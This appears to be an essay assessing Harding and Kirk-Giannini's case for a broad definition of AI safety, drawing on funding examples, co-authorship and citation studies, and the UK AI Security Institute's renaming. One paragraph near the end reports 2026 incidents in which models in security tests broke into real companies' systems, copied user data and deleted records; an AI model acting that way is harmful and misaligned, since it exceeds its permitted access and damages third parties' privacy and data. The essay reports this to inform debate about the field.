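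Technical work is also easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. Engineers can measure whether a filter lets through less abuse, but they can't yet check a method for controlling a system that doesn't exist. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow for exceptions, such as scalable oversight, where researchers use present models to stand in for future ones. Still, they object to a definition that requires researchers to show that the work that is easiest to check is relevant to something else.

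Harding and Kirk-Giannini's remaining worry is *safetywashing*, which generally means presenting something as progress on safety when it is not. They have in mind developers who talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. If "safety" meant only preventing future catastrophe, a company could warn about extinction while opposing rules on the products it sells now. But under a broad definition, a company could also advertise its success in reducing offensive language while resisting outside tests for dangerous capabilities.

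### Catastrophic risks without automatic priority

Someone who fears extinction may think the Safe Scenario is more dangerous, because projects to prevent catastrophe would have to compete with everything else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these projects would lose only their automatic priority. People in the Safe Scenario will still put them first if they reduce more harm than other work, and if they don't, putting them first was a mistake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add in a parenthesis that they suspect work on catastrophe will not reduce more harm than other work.

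The reply is valid whether or not Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about this, but the benefit of the wider definition depends on it. If every catastrophe project were better than every social-harm project, the same projects would get funded in the Safe and Catastrophic Scenarios, and the wider definition would have no benefit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect a stronger claim is true, but they only need some social-harm projects to be better than the weakest catastrophe projects that would otherwise get money.

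Suppose a foundation can fund five projects. Six applicants want to work on catastrophe, and their projects would avert 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1 units of expected harm. Four others want to work on social harms, and their projects would avert 6, 5, 4 and 3 units.

| How the foundation chooses | Projects it funds | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, with accurate reviewers | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 35 |
| Catastrophe projects only | 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 | 29 |
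| Freely, but reviewers undervalue catastrophe projects by a factor of two | 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 | 32 |
| Freely, but reviewers undervalue catastrophe projects by a factor of three | 9, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 27 |

With accurate reviewers, free choice averts six more units of harm than a catastrophe-only rule, even though the three best projects are all about catastrophe. Reviewers who undervalue catastrophe by a factor of three score the best catastrophe project at 3 and the next at about 2.7, so they fund all four social-harm projects and only one on catastrophe. This averts less harm than the catastrophe-only rule would. The opposite bias does less damage, because however badly reviewers undervalue the social-harm projects, at worst they fund the five best catastrophe projects and avert 29 units.

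The argument therefore depends on reviewers judging merit fairly well, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own point about existing systems is a reason to doubt that they will. If work on existing systems is easier to assess, a cautious reviewer may prefer it even when a more speculative project has the higher expected value. A foundation that knew its reviewers had this bias could reserve some of its money for work on catastrophe. In the example, if it reserved three of the five places, even the reviewers who are wrong by a factor of three would choose the best projects within each group and avert the full 35 units. This foundation could accept the Safety Conception and still depart from the Safe Scenario, because it would no longer rank all projects on one list. Deciding how many places to reserve would also require a judgement about merit, but a less detailed one.

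Reviewers would also need a common scale for very different harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attempts such comparisons using the Delphi method, in which experts rate items over several rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results. The 272 experts estimated how severe each of 24 risks could become by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, across ten areas of harm, including physical injury, privacy and democratic norms. They rated five risks as the most severe: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information.

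This mixture gives some support to the weaker claim that Harding and Kirk-Giannini need, since researchers on social harms have long studied the last two risks on the list. But the experts rated risks, not research projects, and research may be able to do little about a severe risk. The scale's highest rating, "catastrophic", also covers anything that kills more than a million people or does more than $100 billion of damage, so an expert who thought AI might kill everyone could not rate that outcome any higher.

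Some people give extinction far more weight than any other harm. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance that such issues "cease to even matter" after extinction. If every reviewer in the Safe Scenario agreed with Tegmark, they would probably fund much the same projects as reviewers in the Catastrophic Scenario.

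### Whether the standard settles the answer in advance

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each scenario by how much it reduces harm from AI, and they define the Safe Scenario as the one where people choose projects by how much harm from AI each project would reduce. The result follows almost directly from this definition, because if people know what each project will achieve, choosing the best from the whole list can't be worse than choosing the best from part of it. This holds however the list is restricted, which is why they can move so quickly from two rival definitions to all of them.

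It also makes the argument less informative about AI safety. A charity that funds only cancer research will probably save fewer lives than one that funds whatever saves the most lives, but few people would conclude from this that oncology should include the study of malaria.

Purpose (B) is fair to defenders of the Catastrophic Conception, because extinction is a harm and they can accept the standard while disputing the numbers. But they could also propose a different purpose, such as helping to prevent catastrophe, and the same reasoning would then favour the Catastrophic Scenario. To rule that out, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have to show that the field ought to be concerned with all harm from AI, which is very close to their own conclusion.

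### From a definition to a scenario

A definition determines which projects belong to a field, whereas a scenario also includes a way of ranking them. People could adopt the Safety Conception and rank projects badly, or agree that bias research is AI safety and still fund it last. A narrow definition also need not do harm if someone else funds the projects it excludes. If a second foundation in the invented example, devoted to AI ethics, funded all four social-harm projects, the AI safety foundation could specialise in preventing catastrophe without leaving any of them unfunded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare what the AI safety community would do in each scenario, but they don't say what the AI ethics community would be doing.

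How much a definition changes funding and expert advice depends on who makes those decisions. Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 suggests that the effect can be weak. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas observed that the summit's declaration stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the United Nations' development goals. On the same page, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the summit had defined safety narrowly, around existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had in effect ignored a decade of research on the harms of present systems.

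Both could be right, if the governments signed a broad text at a meeting with a narrow agenda. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the manifest concept would then be broad and the operative one narrow. They want to change the operative concept, so a broad declaration wouldn't satisfy them. But they don't explain how better arguments about the definition would change what officials and funders do.

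### Concept creep

Other writers think a broad concept has its own disadvantages. Fearnley and Habli discuss these using the term *concept creep*, which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" to mean repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The concept later spread *horizontally* to new kinds of behaviour, such as bullying online or among adults at work, and *vertically* to milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts.

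Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has crept both horizontally and vertically as AI has become more complex and more widely used. They start from engineers' traditional concern with people, property and the environment. Horizontal creep added systemic injustice and existential risk. Vertical creep lowered the threshold for harm to health, so that it now includes anxiety or low mood as well as trauma.

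By this measure, extinction is as recent an addition to AI safety as discrimination, but other people start the history elsewhere and so disagree about who is stretching the term. *Alignment and Safety Part One* describes how people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015, and broadened it to problems like self-driving cars crashing to make their concern respectable. Alondra Nelson told Semafor that the first work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition, and that the British government was trying to narrow it.

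Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the wider concept. It encourages people who manage risk to look at many harms together, including how they interact and where reducing one would increase another. It also pushes developers to be specific, because when "safe" could refer to so many things, a developer writing a safety case has to state which harms it covers, why they matter, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

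They also see several drawbacks. Researchers have split into factions over what the field includes, and some who work on safe AI don't want to be associated with the movements focused on existential risk. The boundaries with AI ethics and AI governance blur, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a problem. Mixing safety with other good properties can also make it harder to design tests, and it lets developers pass off a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. This is also safetywashing, but it results from a concept that is too loose, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about one that is too narrow.

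Fearnley and Habli cite Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper as one of several that defend a definition, and draw on its account of why boundaries matter. They don't say whether its definition is right. They also decline to judge whether the creep is progress overall, but they warn that treating everything as a safety issue could leave the word with no practical meaning.

### Overload

Fearnley and Habli attribute the worry about overloading the field to Tasioulas and to Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor. It is doubtful that Tasioulas fully shares this worry, because after the remark about "all values under the sun", he told the University of Oxford he hoped the stretching was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive".

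Albergotti does make the objection in Semafor. He compares AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, and asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no single agency or profession could do all that, and that the people who guard against bioweapons probably shouldn't also check whether image generators produce diverse enough images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Semafor that different problems need different names because it is usually wiser to think about them separately.

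Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a field differs from an agency. Medicine includes both surgeons and epidemiologists, and nobody expects one person to do both jobs. The Safety Conception likewise allows bioweapons specialists to keep specialising. But this answer fits less well with their recommendation that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Albergotti's comparison also supports the point about other funders. The United States has separate agencies for discrimination and pollution, so the workplace safety agency can leave those problems to others without leaving people unprotected.

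### The renaming of the British institute

Albergotti also warned in March 2024 that a broad concept would expose work on catastrophe to "toxic political discourse". Someone at a meeting of experts who advise the White House had told Semafor of a similar worry that "AI safety" would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI". A broad term might have the opposite effect. An article in The Conversation on the Bletchley declaration suggested that "safety" had been a politically neutral banner for people from industry, government and civil society.

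Events in Britain eleven months after Albergotti's warning are a partial test. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the change alarmed specialists including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had argued for a broad definition of AI safety.

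The UK government said the new name made the institute's focus clearer, and linked the change to public confidence and economic growth. It did not give political dispute as a reason. Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote that the name matched what the public expected of such a body. Other evidence fits the warning better. Fortune (2025) reported the renaming alongside an American push against risk-averse AI policy. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a post by a founding research director of the institute, says more directly that the Trump administration and technology interests had used the association between "AI safety" and "wokeness" as a weapon, that early work on bias in language models had made this easier, and that it led to "some rebranding as 'AI security'", though that passage doesn't name the institute. The promise not to focus on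 "freedom of speech" also suggests that ministers had this dispute in mind, because they would otherwise have had little reason to make it.

It is less clear that the institute's breadth was the cause. Fearnley and Habli record that in 2024 its official list of properties relevant to safety included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. But when the institute changed its name, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start", and Kyle said its work "won't change". If they were right, the breadth was mostly in its official list rather than in its work.

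Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper doesn't discuss the renaming, but they could cite it in reply to Albergotti, who feared that a broad label would damage work on catastrophe. That work survived in Britain, where Kyle told the committee chair that the institute had to consider risks from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Bias lost its place instead, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would expect when officials adopt a narrower concept.

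Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't dismiss the political worry altogether, because purpose (B) is practical. If calling bias research "AI safety" led governments to cut all safety research, that would count against the Safety Conception by their own standard. Kyle could also reply that other funders cover bias. He wrote in his letter that other programmes in his department were dealing with it, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. Whether people in Britain are worse protected then depends on how much those programmes can do, and he gave no budget for them in the letter.

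## What the definition would change in the split between present harms and existential risk

Harding and Kirk-Giannini end their paper with practical recommendations. They want researchers to publish work on social and catastrophic harms in the same places, and they want new conferences and journals if the existing ones can't take both. They think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Funders of AI safety should consider projects whose applicants never mention catastrophe, and governments should hear from experts on both kinds of harm when they discuss AI safety. Researchers should also read more widely, so that people who study deception by AI systems, for example, draw on social research about misinformation.

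Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many readers to find these suggestions "obviously sensible". Most are sensible even if the Safety Conception is wrong, since someone who thinks AI safety is only about extinction could still learn from research on misinformation. The definition makes the most difference to funders, because a foundation that supports "AI safety" has to decide who can apply.

Safety and ethics researchers already share venues to some extent. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the same seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing. But not every topic is spread evenly across conferences. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

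### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They don't discuss Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper, but their results bear on how much its recommendations would have to change. They selected the 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped the co-authors of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers.

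Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-author links join two people in the same camp. Their other percentages imply that the figure would be about 51% if people chose co-authors without regard to camp. They also counted the steps between people who had never worked together, where two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the camp labels at random on the same network.

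To assign the labels, Roytburg and Miller drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A paper had to match at least one term, and a language model then checked that its main topic was safety or ethics. Each paper's score was the share of its matched terms that came from the safety list. This gave 2,874 purely safety papers, 2,959 purely ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They also scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

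Some of the terms don't reliably show which camp a paper belongs to. The safety list includes "interpretability" and "explainability", so a study of how to explain a loan refusal to the applicant could count as safety research. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the lists had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the scores still depended on the terms.

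The author labels come from the same papers as the links between authors, so two people who wrote all their papers together will always get the same label. Some of the agreement between co-authors therefore comes from the method itself, and comparing the result with random labels doesn't correct for this.

Other numbers in the study also make the split look shallower. More than half of the authors in the network, 2,328 of the 4,564, had matched terms from both lists. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps only 15.0% of the time, less often than pairs from opposite camps. The figure for pairs of safety researchers was 23.6%, so much of the gap between pairs within a camp and pairs across camps seems to come from how closely safety researchers work with one another. By seven steps, that gap was no longer statistically significant.

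Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps. But the figure is still 86.4% when the camp labels are assigned at random, so it mostly reflects the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else. The two camps are probably separate to some degree, but the study doesn't show that they are nearly closed to each other.

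The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now runs the kind of joint conference that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. Roytburg and Miller welcome the conference but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### How often researchers engage with the other field

People can answer each other's arguments without writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for such responses in 3,555 papers. They took 1,775 from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They don't cite Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper either.

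They distinguish four ways of dealing with the split. In *radical confrontation*, researchers try to discredit the other side. In *disengagement*, they ignore its concerns. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, each side acknowledges the other but pursues its own agenda, and they don't discuss where they conflict. In *critical bridging*, researchers address the disagreements directly and look for problems they can work on together.

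A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measured how far the paper combined the concerns, methods or ways of framing problems of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high. They left out 19 papers because they couldn't get the full text.

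| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Wherever they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not an independent check. They checked only 100 of the 3,373 papers that the model had labelled disengaged. If the model was wrong about 2% of those 3,373, about 67 more papers belong in the other three groups, which now contain 163.

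The word "disengagement" also implies more than the scores can show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, but they apply the label to any paper that scores low. Someone who improves an image classifier's handling of blurred photographs without mentioning fairness hasn't refused to do anything. Most papers in any two neighbouring specialisms would probably score low on a test like this.

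Open hostility was rare and came mostly from the ethics side, where 1.48% of papers were confrontational, against 0.34% on the safety side. Safety papers were more likely to fall under coexistence or bridging. Most papers in both fields, 75% in ethics and 60% in safety, never referred to the other field.

### Whether the research is continuous

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for integration depends on their claim that research on social harms is continuous with research on catastrophic ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of topics partly supports this claim, because both fields study interpretability, AI governance, flawed benchmarks and ways of teaching human values to machines.

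Ethics and safety researchers often ask different questions about the same topic. In interpretability, ethics researchers tend to ask whether an explanation helps the person affected by a decision, while safety researchers want to understand a model's workings well enough to monitor and control it. On governance, ethics researchers focus mostly on who is liable when something goes wrong, and safety researchers on whether a system stays reliable throughout its life. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves out some of the ethics work on these shared topics, such as explanations meant only to help someone challenge a decision.

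The fields overlap most directly in work on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Typically, researchers take a safety technique for training models on people's preferences and ask the ethical question of whose preferences to use.

None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with adversarial robustness, or how well a system withstands deliberate attacks. About 20% of the disengaged papers did, and at that rate about twelve of the bridging papers would have too. This is awkward for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who use adversarial robustness as an example of technical work that applies to any kind of harm. Their comparison of hate speech with bomb-making instructions also suggests that people working on these two problems should have a lot to discuss.

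The result weakens the expectation that a shared mechanism will lead ethics and safety researchers to talk to each other, but it doesn't refute the claim of continuity. If a defence works equally well against both kinds of attack, its inventor has no particular reason to write about the relationship between ethics and safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that ethics conferences now publish research on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Researchers in both fields can therefore work on the same technical problem without engaging with each other.

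The two fields have a better reason to talk, because safeguards can have side effects that the other field studies. Toxicity filters, for example, can harm some groups of speakers. Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a learning method both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. This reason to talk would hold under any definition of AI safety.

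In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, found by searching databases in November 2023 and following citations. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can mislead a system, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They concluded that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude people who are committed to safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

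They wrote before Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, but they too want a more inclusive idea of the field. However, their evidence supports only part of the Safety Conception. They searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so it isn't surprising that they found a lot of robustness research. They left out online forums where people discuss existential risk, and bias isn't one of the eight types of risk they used. Most of the variety they found is within reliability engineering, and they recommend treating AI safety as a continuation of older work on the safety of technology. This fits the Engineering Conception at least as well as the Safety Conception.

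Events in 2026 also made it harder to separate present harms from future ones. On 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. One model copied user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and did not consider this a new kind of misalignment. Researchers have long discussed AI systems that do damage in pursuit of a task, often as a future risk. These incidents caused real but not catastrophic harm, including a loss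 of privacy, a standard topic in AI ethics. Under the Safety Conception, research on preventing such incidents belongs to AI safety because of the harm they do. Under an exclusive Catastrophic Conception, it belongs only as preparation for something worse, which leaves out an obvious reason for doing it. The incidents don't connect every social harm to catastrophe, though, and an unfair hiring tool has much less in common with them.

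### Objections to bringing the groups together

Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. Some people in AI ethics say that work on unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some people on the technical side say that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. Putting everyone in one field wouldn't settle these complaints, because both are partly about how to divide resources, and a shared funding committee would still have to decide that every year.

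Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support cooperation on particular problems but doubt that merging the communities would be feasible or desirable. The communities have different priorities and funding sources. Separate groups can also follow independent lines of inquiry, which they might lose in what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a "forced synthesis". If one group has made a bad assumption about how AI will develop, it helps to have another that doesn't share it.

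This objection is stronger against some of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendations than against others. A conference can accept papers from people who disagree, and a foundation can fund rival approaches. A company team usually has one manager and one set of priorities, so it is more likely to lose the diversity that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want to protect. The studies of co-authors and papers can't show whether the benefits of integration would outweigh that loss, because they measure how separate the researchers are, not how much harm the separation causes.

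Merging teams could also put ethics researchers under a definition of safety that leaves out their work. The narrow definition, centred on catastrophe, now dominates developers' safety frameworks. Silva and Oduro name only two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, and they include Cohere because its framework covers harm in ordinary use, including discrimination. At a company with a more typical framework, bias researchers who joined the safety team might have to explain how their work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Silva and Oduro warn against using their findings to argue for absorbing research on race "into safety on safety's existing terms". Harding and Kirk-Giannini want those terms to change, so they could reply that a company should widen its definition before it merges its teams, but their recommendation doesn't mention this condition.

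Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objects even to a wide definition. Chen is policy director of Data & Society, a research institute, and was responding to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said AI safety should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity. Chen thought this was clever politics but feared it would limit which remedies people could ask for. People who object to how AI companies collect data or weaken workers' power might be able to ask only for audits, evaluations and risk mitigation.

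Chen takes the warning from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s, the Truman administration presented racial equality partly as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate, so reformers focused on modernising the police and making procedures fair. Chen thinks officials could similarly improve how companies manage their AI systems without asking whether the companies should have so much power.

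Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a problem because their definition leaves out much research on power and legitimacy. A government could follow their advice and invite an ethics researcher to a meeting on AI safety, but rule that the question of who has the right to use a system is off topic. They could reply that the researcher can raise it elsewhere, since the Safety Conception doesn't claim to cover everything that matters about AI. That reply works only if the government also holds a meeting where the question can be raised.

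Chen's historical comparison doesn't show that talk of safety must lead to weak remedies. Wang points out that the European Union's AI Act rejects some uses of AI, such as facial recognition, because their risks are unacceptable. Such a ban goes well beyond auditing, even though lawmakers justified it by the risks.

Wang also suggests treating AI safety as a *boundary object* instead of choosing one definition. Sociologists use this term for something that lets different groups cooperate even though each understands it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, used "safe" in connection with civil rights, jobs and biological security, so people who disagreed about the meaning of safety could all support parts of it. Wang thinks keeping the meaning open to dispute also lets people ask whose safety a policy protects.

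Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably answer that funders can't leave the meaning open. A funder must accept or reject each application, and will apply some concept of AI safety in doing so, even if nobody has written it down. Wang's approach may therefore suit a broad political agreement better than a grant programme.

### A separate field for existential risk

Another way to avoid the dispute is to give research on existential risk its own name. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls this research "existential safety" and sets aside many other safety and social issues. Its authors wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They said they were writing for researchers who already cared about existential safety and were not arguing that it was an overriding ethical priority.

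A separate name would let researchers who work on existential risk specialise without claiming the whole of AI safety. Research on privacy and bias could still count as AI safety, and nobody would have to treat extinction and unfair hiring as the same kind of problem.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this solution too, since they intend their argument to apply whatever the separate field is called. But only some of the argument carries over. They criticise the Catastrophic Conception for arbitrarily excluding work that is central to AI safety, and this is a weak objection to a field that doesn't claim to be AI safety. Nobody would expect a field called existential safety to include research on faulty medical scanners. A company would also find it harder to use the narrower name for safetywashing, since praising its work on "existential safety" wouldn't imply that its current products were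 safe.

Their worry about lost knowledge does apply to the new field. If people in it read only one another's papers, they could miss what others have learned about misinformation or how institutions fail. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* opposes this kind of isolation. It notes that many principles relevant to existential safety have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, and describes this as an opportunity for collaboration.

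A field like this could be a specialism within AI safety, as earthquake engineering is within civil engineering. Its members could have their own name and workshops but still publish at general conferences and compete for general funds. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument gives them no reason to oppose that, but they would have reason to object if the specialists also received automatic priority for funding or were the only people governments consulted about AI safety.
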